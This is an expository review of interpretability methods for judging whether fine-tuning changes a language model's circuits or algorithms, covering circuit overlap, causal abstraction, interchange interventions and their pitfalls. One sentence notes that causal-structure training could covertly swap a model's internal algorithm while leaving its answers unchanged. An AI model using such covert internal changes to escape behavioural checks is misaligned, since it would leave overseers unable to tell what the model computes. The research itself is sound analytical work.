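*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) argues that differences between circuits matter for legal reasons. European Union law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write something incompatible. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the Mary and John circuit thousands of times, each time with a different combination of reasonable settings, such as the ablation method, the corrupt prompts and the measure of success.

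7,561 combinations produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits overlapped by only 4%. The most common summary, at 41%, was a widely distributed circuit mostly in the early layers. The next most common, at 28%, was a sparse circuit mostly in the late layers.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable in function, by checking whether two circuits get the same examples right. The measure is Cohen's kappa,

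κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of examples on which two circuits agree (both right or both wrong) and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each is right. The circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but kappa was only 0.015, which implies that about 59.7% was to be expected by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are "functionally uncorrelated", and offers this as a reply to the idea of phantom specialization.

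The two studies conflict less than this suggests, partly because Mahale's circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges. If one circuit has a edges and another has b, with a smaller than b, their Jaccard overlap can't exceed a/b. The paper's counts of circuits at each size imply that in about 47% of pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other. Those pairs can't overlap by more than 4%, even if the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one. The median overlap of 4% therefore probably reflects differences in size more than differences in mechanism. Mahale acknowledges that size distorted several of the pooled results.

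The circuits also differ in how well they perform the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues required theirs to do so, at least in the larger models. Mahale's range in accuracy from 51% for the smallest circuit to 95% for the largest. If "correct" means preferring the right name to the wrong one, 51% is close to chance. Two circuits with that accuracy will agree only by chance, so comparing them can't show whether the full model has one mechanism or two.

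Size and accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, including the most accurate ones. But kappa may be just as low for the Pythia circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, without correcting for chance. That is about how often circuits with unrelated errors would agree. Two such circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of examples, and two that are each right 96% of the time would agree on 92%.

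The studies seem to mean different things by "interchangeable". For Bayat Makou and colleagues, it mainly means that a circuit works about as well on another condition's prompts. For Mahale, it means that two circuits succeed and fail on the same examples. Circuits could pass the first test and fail the second if the model has one mechanism with many redundant connections and each search cuts a different few of them. Each circuit would then fail on the examples that needed the connections it lost. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that two circuits share a mechanism, since two different mechanisms can both be right 95% of the time.

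In Mahale's results, the ablation method and the choice of corrupt prompts together accounted for 79% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size. A comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version therefore needs to use the same settings for both, and even then the conclusion may hold only for those settings.

### The same heads put to a different use

High overlap can also mislead. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 medium. The first was completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the second, the model saw one worked example and then answered a question about colors, such as "On the table, there is a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter. What color is the pencil?" They used path patching to find the most important attention heads for each task.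 The two circuits shared 25 heads, while four were only in the names circuit and three were only in the colors circuit, so the Jaccard overlap was 25/32, or 0.78.

In both circuits, early heads detect a repeated word and late heads copy a word from the prompt to the output. The circuits differ in their middle heads, which determine what the late heads copy. On the names task, three inhibition heads steer the late heads away from the repeated name. On the colors task, three other heads pass on which object the question is about, which steers the late heads toward the right color. The rule of Pandere and colleagues would not detect this difference, because it counts a node overlap of 0.78 as high.

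Merullo and colleagues stress how similar the two processes are, and they have a point at a coarse level of description. But the overlap could come largely from the last step, because both of their tasks end by copying a word from a short list in the prompt. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises the same problem about its own experiments, noting that when two tasks end in the same kind of answer, shared heads may reflect how the model produces the answer rather than how it works the answer out.

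On the colors task, the inhibition heads attended to the color words but spread their signal over all of them, which slightly hurt the answer. The model always named one of the three colors on the table but was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit behaved as it does on the names task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the names circuit.

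That is a gain of 44 percentage points from changing how four existing heads act. If fine-tuning had produced it, researchers who measured only behavior might well have concluded that the model had learned a new ability. But Merullo and colleagues did no training, so their result shows that such a repair is possible but not that fine-tuning would produce it.

Fine-tuning can also reverse a behavior while using mostly the same heads. In another experiment, Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to give the repeated name instead of the right one, so that it continued "Mark gave flowers to" with "Mark". After five epochs, the average logit difference in favor of the right name had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. One of the main heads that had copied the right name now copied the repeated one, and a head that had suppressed the right name now suppressed the repeated one. The inhibition heads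 lost most of their influence.

Most of the changes were in the original circuit, so a list of important heads would look much the same before and after training. Arguably, the copying head still does the same thing, because it copies whatever it attends to, and training mainly changed where it attends. But the model now gives the opposite answer, so it would be odd to say that the circuit survived.

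### Training can shrink a circuit

All these comparisons also assume that a behavior needs a circuit of a certain size. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) shows that training can greatly change this size. In each round, the method ranks the edges with a version of EAP-IG, cuts the weakest (up to 30%), and trains a LoRA correction so that the model's outputs through the remaining edges match those of the original model. It keeps the cut only if task accuracy stays within five percentage points and the model's general ability to predict text barely declines.

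Senthil Kumar tried this on four behaviors in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the resulting circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the original model at comparable accuracy. On average it was 8.1 times smaller. The same procedure without weight changes gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, by a factor of 7.4 on average, so better searching doesn't explain the difference.

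The smaller circuits mostly used old edges. At the median, the circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model contained all the edges of the condensed one. Yet if a circuit lies entirely inside another that is eight times its size, their Jaccard overlap is only 1/8. Containment, the share of the old circuit's edges that are also in the new one, is just as low. Detecting the reuse requires the reverse measure, the share of the new circuit's edges that were already in the old one, which is 100% in this case. Senthil Kumar cautions that even this doesn't show that the computation is unchanged, since fine-tuning changed the weights.

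Ordinary fine-tuning had a similar but milder effect. After standard LoRA training, the circuits were about half their original size. If a smaller circuit like this lay entirely inside the old one, their overlap would be 0.5 even though fine-tuning had added no new edges.

Keeping a fixed number of edges can make a circuit that shrank look like one that was replaced, just as it can with a circuit that grew. If the fine-tuned model needs only 25 of the base model's 50 edges, its top 50 will include 25 that hardly matter, and many of those may not be in the base model's top 50. Fine-tuning can also enlarge a circuit, as it did in the experiments of Chhabra and colleagues.

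### Controls for a claim of a new circuit

A claim that fine-tuning formed a new circuit first needs a baseline from repeated searches. One draws several samples of prompts and searches each model once per sample, with identical settings. Let J(B, B′) be the average overlap between two circuits of the base model, J(F, F′) the same for the fine-tuned model, and J(B, F) the average overlap across the two models. The evidence for a structural change is then

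½ [J(B, B′) + J(F, F′)] − J(B, F).

The corresponding difference was 0.019 for the frequency bands in the largest Pythia model and 0.58 for the small transformers with two separate rules. Without such a baseline, an overlap is hard to interpret. Pandere and colleagues found an edge overlap of 0.39 for Qwen before and after instruction tuning. That would be weak evidence of change if two searches of the same Qwen model shared 0.4, but strong evidence if they shared 0.8. Wang, Hu and colleagues came close to such a baseline by extracting circuits again from altered prompts, but they compared the result with a random network, not with the change during fine-tuning.

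Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches per condition, and five for models with a billion parameters or more, keeping only the edges that most searches find. Finding their 75 circuits with ACDC took about 736 GPU-hours, although gradient-based methods such as EAP-IG need much less compute. On the same models and prompts, EAP-IG and ACDC found circuits with an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60. At ACDC's circuit sizes, EAP-IG's circuits also did the copying task badly, with an accuracy of 15% or less in the four larger models. The baseline and the comparison therefore have to use the same search method.

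If the overlap between the models is clearly below the baseline, one should test each circuit in the other model.

| | Run in the base model | Run in the fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edges found in the base model | Reference score | Are the old edges still enough? |
| Edges found in the fine-tuned model | Could the base model already use these edges? | Reference score |

The top right cell matters most. If the old edges do about as well in the fine-tuned model as the new ones, the behavior doesn't need the added edges, even if the overlap is low. Chhabra and colleagues found this after long training. If the old edges fail in the fine-tuned model, but circuits from repeated searches of that model work on each other's prompts, the behavior depends on connections outside the old circuit. That would be the best evidence for a new circuit that comparing components can give. The bottom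 left cell is informative only if the base model can already do the task, and it mostly couldn't for sums up to 500.

The test should be the strict one, which keeps only the selected edges. Including a case where the mechanisms are known to differ, such as the small transformers with two rules, also helps to check that the test can fail.

Passing this test is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it was in the Pythia study, where both conditions used the same weights and each edge therefore connected identical components. Here, the base model's list of edges is tested with the fine-tuned model's weights, so the same edge may carry different information or affect the receiving component differently. In the Mary and John example, the base model's circuit would pass the test perfectly in the fine-tuned model, even though the late head now uses a different signal.

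## Comparing circuits by the algorithm they implement

Researchers need a hypothesis about what a signal represents to notice that a head now uses a different one. In the Mary and John example, the signal could represent either the repeated name or its position. Causal abstraction extends this kind of test to any algorithm researchers can write down, regardless of which heads carry out the steps.

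### Writing an algorithm as a causal model

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. A person might add the first two and then add the third to the result. To test whether the network does the same, one first writes this procedure as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a function that computes each variable from others:

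S = a + b
output = S + c

This is the left grouping, (a + b) + c. In the right grouping, a + (b + c), the intermediate variable is T = b + c and the output is a + T. The network is also a causal model, but its variables are its many activations.

An alignment map connects the two by assigning each variable X of the algorithm a set of activations, Π_X, and a function that translates their values into a value of X. For S, the set might be one head's output at one position, and the function would determine which output vectors stand for 9. The sets can't overlap, and the map leaves out activations that belong to none of them.

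An interchange intervention is activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result. One runs the network on a source input, saves the activations in Π_X, and inserts them into a run on a base input. Then one does the same in the algorithm, by computing X from the source and inserting its value into the calculation for the base. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses real runs to map activations to values of X, so one doesn't need to know the vector for 9 beforehand. Whatever values the activations take when a + b is 9 stand for 9. If the same values also occurred when a + b was 10, the map would be inconsistent and the algorithm would not fit.

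The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if it makes no difference whether one intervenes first and then translates, or translates first and then intervenes:

τ(N after i) = A after ω(i)

Here i is any intervention on the network N that the map can translate, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm A. The function τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables.

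This relation either holds or fails, and in practice algorithms often fit a trained network only partly. Researchers therefore usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(x; Π_X ← x′) = A(x; X ← x′)]

The sum runs over a set D of pairs (x, x′), where x is the base input and x′ is the source input. The arrow means "takes its value from the run on", and the term 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If x and x′ were always the same input, patching would change nothing, and IIA would be the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

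### Telling two ways of adding apart

(a + b) + c and a + (b + c) give the same output on every input, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them, but intervening on the intermediate sum can. Take the base input (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, and the source input (4, 5, 9). In (a + b) + c, replacing the base's a + b with the source's gives 9 + 3 = 12. In a + (b + c), replacing the base's b + c with the source's gives 1 + 14 = 15.

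The choice of source matters because the two groupings sometimes predict the same output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the swap with the source (4, 5, 6), for which both groupings predict 12. The predictions coincide whenever a and c differ by the same amount between base and source. With numbers from 1 to 10, this happens in 6.7% of all base–source pairs, so at a site that carries a + b, the grouping a + (b + c) would still get an IIA of about 0.07.

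Even (4, 5, 9) doesn't identify what a site carries, because other contents would produce the same outputs:

| What the site carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | With source (4, 5, 9) | With source (2, 4, 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| c | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| a + b | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 | 12 |
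| a + b + c | 15 | 18 | 13 |

The source (2, 4, 7) gives a different output for every row. A single pair of base and source still proves little, since a network might treat other numbers differently. With three numbers from 1 to 10, there are a thousand possible inputs and so a million pairs.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues prefer swapping to training a probe, a small classifier that reads a + b off the activations, because a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. Swapping changes the output only if later steps depend on what was swapped.

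### Sites that only hold the inputs

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow intermediate variables only at activations beyond the inputs, because if the alignment map could place S at the inputs, both groupings would get a perfect IIA no matter how the network adds. Swapping in the source's a and b there would change the input to 4 + 5 + 3, and any network that adds correctly would output 12. Swapping in b and c would likewise give 15.

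This rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because later layers may still hold the numbers separately. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They then used distributed alignment search, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), to test every layer for each of the three numbers, each sum of two, and the total. The method learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps only some of the rotated dimensions, so it can find a variable spread over many neurons.

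Up to layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could swap a, b or c individually, which suggests that the network had not yet added anything. Yet the map for the total was perfect in every layer, including these. This is probably because dimensions that hold the three numbers separately also determine their sum, so swapping those dimensions changes the output exactly as swapping the sum would. A high IIA for a + b therefore shows that a site carries enough information to determine a + b. Showing that the network has added the two numbers also requires showing that neither a nor b can still be swapped alone.

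By layer 11, Pîslar and colleagues could still swap only the total. In the intermediate layers, a + b had a higher interchange intervention accuracy than the other two partial sums. They attribute this to GPT-2's attention heads, which cannot attend to later tokens, so the model has access to a but not c when it processes b. Even a + b fit only some of the patched runs.

They conclude that the model is in different states for different inputs, and they propose combining algorithms, so that the left grouping describes some inputs and an algorithm without partial sums describes the rest. Assigning more inputs to the left grouping makes a stronger claim about the network but lowers the IIA. In studies of fine-tuning, one may therefore have to limit the claim that two models implement the same algorithm to a share of inputs, and that share could change during training.

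### What fine-tuning could change

Suppose a base model uses the left grouping, and one head carries a + b. Fine-tuning could change the model in at least the following ways. The outputs are again for the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 9).

| What fine-tuning did | Base model, swap at the old head | Fine-tuned model, swap at the old head | Fine-tuned model, swap at another head |
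| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same algorithm, executed more accurately | 12, with frequent slips | 12, with few slips | 6 |
| Different algorithm in the same heads | 12 | 15 | 6 |
| Same algorithm in different heads | 12 | 6 | 12 |

If we compare components, the second change counts as old, because the heads are the same, and the third counts as new. Comparing algorithms gives the opposite answer for both. The duplicate heads that appeared when Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentences resemble the third case, since they did the same jobs as heads already in the circuit.

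Ordinary fine-tuning on sums rewards only correct outputs, which the two groupings share, so a switch between them would be a side effect of training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turns causal abstraction into a training method that teaches a network to respond to interchange interventions as a chosen algorithm would. In principle, someone could use this method to deliberately replace a model's algorithm without changing any of its ordinary answers.

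The first row of the table is harder to establish than it looks, because IIA depends on both which algorithm the model uses and how accurately the model executes it. An error in the final addition counts as a mismatch even if the partial sum was right. If fine-tuning raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 99%, its IIA for the left grouping will probably rise too, even if the model already used that grouping. Comparing the patched run's answer with the model's own answer to 4 + 5 + 3, instead of with 12, can reduce this problem. If the head carries all the information about a and b that the output depends on, the two answers should agree even when both are wrong.

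Comparing algorithms doesn't help when the base model can't do the task at all. Geiger, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another. It answered 88% correctly, and they found that it partly followed the algorithm that had generated the right answers. To tell whether fine-tuning built that algorithm or only connected it to the output, we would need to know whether the base model already contained it, and the base model had no way of giving these answers.

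Strictly speaking, a base model that gets some sums wrong doesn't implement addition. It implements a messier procedure that includes those errors, so fine-tuning that corrects them changes the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that almost implements a simple algorithm. They suggest that the simple description may explain more than the accurate one, perhaps because it predicts more, or because something in the wider system treats the exceptions as mistakes and tends to correct them. Fine-tuning on correct sums arguably plays that correcting role. On this view, one can say that the base model already used the left grouping, only badly, but that claim depends on how many exceptions one tolerates.

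### The Clock and the Pizza

In a well-known example, small networks trained from scratch learned different algorithms for the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. Many of the networks learned to place each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is 2πk/59 and the whole number k sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie.

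What happens next depends on the network:

1. In the Clock algorithm, the network multiplies coordinates to add the two angles, which gives the point at angle w(a + b). The score for a candidate answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)).
2. In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two points. The line from the center of the circle through this midpoint depends only on a + b, so the network can work out the answer from the "slice" in which the midpoint lies. The score for c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

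Both scores are highest when c is the right answer. But the Pizza's extra factor is close to zero when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then near the center, where all the slices meet. The networks make up for this by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it answered 32.8% of the sums correctly, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

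"The Clock and the Pizza" used two measures to classify the networks. The first is how similarly an answer's score responds to small shifts of the two points that represent a and b. In the Pizza, the responses should match, because the score depends only on the midpoint, and shifting either point moves the midpoint equally. In the Clock, which multiplies the coordinates of the two points, the effect of shifting one point depends on where the other lies. The similarity was 99% in the paper's typical Pizza network and 33% in its typical Clock network. The second measure, distance irrelevance, is low if the right answer's score depends on a − b. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

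Zhong and colleagues varied how far attention could depend on the input, and this strongly influenced which algorithm a network learned. Networks with little of this freedom mostly learned the Pizza and those with much of it mostly learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task used circles at all. Even when a network answers all 3,481 possible sums correctly, it may be unclear which algorithm it uses.

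Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. Under the original theorem, one can recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, including the right answer. Neurons on other circles respond to other groups, and the right answer is where the groups overlap. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers.

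The two papers give nearly the same account of what happens inside the networks. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits compute their features in very different ways. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph, which a programmer can write with a linked list or a queue. The more detailed description predicts which sums a network will get wrong when some of its circles are removed. The more general one predicts how many circles a network will learn, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Neither prediction follows from the other description, which is a reason to keep both.

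### The verdict depends on the grain

Whether two models use the same algorithm to add three numbers also depends on how finely the algorithm is described. A model that computes (a + b) + c and one that computes a + (b + c) both "add the inputs", but their algorithms differ if the description includes partial sums. Two models that both compute a + b first might still differ in how they do so, perhaps because one uses the Clock algorithm and the other uses the Pizza algorithm. At a fine enough level of detail, any two models with different weights would count as different.

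A very coarse description is just as unhelpful. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that any behavior can be described by a causal model with only two variables, an input and an output. For adding three numbers, this model is the one-step algorithm "output = a + b + c", which fits every network that gives the right answers. Pîslar and colleagues likewise note that in their own tests, an algorithm without internal structure is faithful only because it specifies nothing about the inside of the network. So when a study finds that fine-tuning preserved an algorithm, it matters whether that algorithm could have failed to fit a network that gives the right answers.

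A system can have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly going through it and swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order. A description can include every comparison, only the list after each pass, or only the unsorted and sorted lists. All three are exact abstractions of the program, but the last is equally true of every other sorting program.

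In practice, the researcher who writes down the candidate algorithm chooses its level of detail. The choice need not be arbitrary. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecks because a target is crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. A good description of a cause includes the differences that matter to the effect and leaves out those that don't. So to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, the researcher first has to specify the effect. The grouping makes no difference to the answers to ordinary sums, so a description of what causes those answers should leave it out. It matters a great deal, though, if the effect is what happens when someone edits the head that carries a + b.

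### What it takes to implement an algorithm

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that run the algorithm. Component overlap compares two circuits by their parts, task accuracy compares them by what they compute, and causal abstraction is meant to compare them by their algorithms. Quite different parts can run the same algorithm, which philosophers call multiple realization, so an algorithm found in new attention heads after fine-tuning isn't necessarily a new algorithm.

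Geiger, Harding and Icard mostly use Marr to argue that the same computation can be described at many levels of detail. For example, stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, leaves many details open. Adam is a more specific version that fixes how the updates work, and a program that runs Adam must also fix a learning rate. Someone who runs that program is using stochastic gradient descent, Adam, and Adam with that learning rate, and none of these is the only correct description of the algorithm.

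Their own definition of implementation has two steps. First, one may redescribe the system in new variables, as long as no information is lost. They call this a translation, such as a rotation of the activation space. Then one groups the new variables and tests for a constructive abstraction, as before. A system implements an algorithm if some admissible translation passes this test. The first step is often necessary. On one task, an earlier study found that no grouping of a trained network's neurons fit the expected algorithm, but a rotation of the same activations did. A low IIA may therefore mean only that one tried the wrong map.

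Their main example shows how much depends on the word "admissible". The task is to look at two pairs of shapes and answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One circuit checks each pair separately and compares the results. Another circuit checks the first pair but works out the final answer from all four shapes at once, without checking the second pair separately. One can still define a variable for whether the second pair matches, because it matches exactly when the first check and the final answer agree. With this translation, the second circuit implements the first one's algorithm. But setting the new variable requires replacing the function that computes the final answer, which is a much larger intervention than overwriting an activation.

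Geiger, Harding and Icard accept a permissive definition of implementation, under which the second circuit implements the first one's algorithm, because the translation gives full control over the second circuit in that algorithm's terms. They accept this definition even though a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) implies that, with no limits on the translation, nearly every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. But they reject the assumption that every true claim about implementation explains something. Many people would deny that the second circuit really uses the first one's algorithm, and Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about which explanations are good, which depends on what one wants to predict.

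They mention that people usually want an explanation to do more than account for behavior they have already observed. For example, people want to know what the system will do with new inputs, including ones nobody thought of when defining the task, and how it will respond to further learning, such as fine-tuning.

With three numbers, the first aim could justify the finer grain. Suppose two networks have learned to represent partial sums only up to 20, because their training data contained no number above 10. Given 2 + 3 + 18, the one that adds the left pair first needs the partial sum 5, but the one that adds the right pair first needs 21, which is outside that range. If both networks can read the number 18, the first is more likely to get the answer right. This gives someone who expects such inputs a reason to count the groupings as different algorithms, but not someone who will only use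 small numbers.

The second aim is harder to meet. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that predicting the effects of further training requires some understanding of how the system learns, which an algorithm for its present behavior doesn't include. Two models could match at every level of detail tested and still respond differently to further fine-tuning, for example because one contains an unused circuit that a little training would reactivate.

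## How far interventions can identify an algorithm

Suppose that swapping a + b in a fine-tuned model always changes the answer as the left grouping predicts. This doesn't establish that the model runs this algorithm or, if the base model passes the same test, that fine-tuning preserved it. A rival algorithm could also pass the test, and the alignment map may add something to the network instead of only describing it.

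### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rivals by brute force. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways, for instance:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

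These formulas are equally detailed, so they are competing descriptions, unlike coarse and fine descriptions of bubble sort. A network of this depth could implement any of 56 such formulas.

The network is small enough for a computer to check every subset of its neurons and connections. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly when run alone, and found 85. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. Then they started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network where it fits. They tried only two algorithms, and both fit with an IIA of 100%, in a total of 159 different ways.

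One circuit can have so many interpretations partly because the researcher decides which activations stand for "true". Suppose a neuron's activation is about 0 when inputs a and b are both 0, about 1 when only one of them is 1, and about 2 when both are. The neuron computes a OR b if activations above 0.5 stand for "true", and a AND b if the cutoff is 1.5. Later neurons may rule out one of these readings, but often they don't.

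Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only by a connection that has no effect, because the search didn't require circuits to be minimal. The finding that two algorithms both fit perfectly is harder to dismiss.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates. This makes it hard to guess how many explanations a language model would have, since language models are far larger but also learn far more tasks.

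Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. A claim that fine-tuning changed the algorithm needs stronger evidence. Even if one algorithm fits the base model and another fits the fine-tuned model, the underlying algorithm may not have changed, because both may fit both models. Researchers therefore have to test the same list of algorithms on both models.

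### When any map is allowed

In those experiments, each variable had to correspond to a set of whole neurons, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if one allows any reversible map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as one can with all finite texts.
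2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are fairly mild. For example, the second almost always holds in a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs, the kind researchers normally test.

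The example with three numbers shows roughly why the theorem holds. Suppose we want the right grouping, a + (b + c), to fit when the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 9). Since a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can calculate b + c from them and put this sum in one coordinate and everything else about the input in the others. After the swap, the coordinates describe the input (1, 2, 3) but with b + c = 14, a combination no real input produces. The map has to turn this combination back into activations, and nothing restricts which ones. By the third condition, some activations make the network output 15, so we can choose a map that uses those.

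We could just as easily choose another map that makes the left grouping fit the same network, by sending its impossible combination to activations that output 12. Both groupings would get a perfect IIA, because the map performs the calculation that distinguishes them.

The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tests whether this is possible, using a reversible neural network as the map. One task was to compare two pairs of vectors, as in the example with shapes. With linear maps, two candidate algorithms fit less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network being studied computed their variables. With the nonlinear map, they fit almost perfectly in every layer. IIA exceeded 80% even when the network being studied had random weights.

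The same thing happened with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The candidate algorithm determines whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the two largest models learned the task, but with nonlinear maps the algorithm perfectly fit untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage.

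However, IIA was low when the test sentences contained none of the names used to train the map. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not exposed this failure.

### What a limit to linear maps assumes

A rotation is much less able to implement the algorithm itself. In the largest Pythia model, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with linear maps roughly tracked the model's task accuracy during training, so it could be used to distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

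However, the limit assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode each variable in a linear subspace of their activations, and evidence of exceptions is growing. If a linear test fails, the variable may be missing, or the network may encode it in some other way.

This ambiguity could make fine-tuning look as if it had built an algorithm that the base model already computed. As the Pythia model trained, simpler and simpler maps were enough to fit the algorithm. If fine-tuning had the same effect on a variable that the base model computed but encoded nonlinearly, IIA with linear maps would jump even though the variable wasn't new. Allowing nonlinear maps wouldn't solve the problem, since they might fit the algorithm to the base model whatever it computed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers no principled way to choose between these errors. Even linear maps sometimes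 had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can add something the model didn't compute.

### The dispute over dormant directions

A swap along a single direction can succeed even if the network never uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

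(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always 0.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, raises both units by 2, so the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped the third unit. But the swap didn't change the third unit, and the other two don't affect the output in a normal run.

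Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden activations but writes to a stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its activation space can't affect its output. In the Mary and John circuit, they studied the MLP layer between the heads that send the position signal and the heads that receive it. Earlier work had found no significant role for this layer, but using distributed alignment search, they found a direction there that seemed to carry the signal.

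The effect of a swap was measured by how much it reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
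| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore call the MLP direction an "interpretability illusion" and consider the residual-stream direction faithful to the model's computation.

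Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the same test to the third unit of the tiny network, which both sides agree carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a faithful direction.

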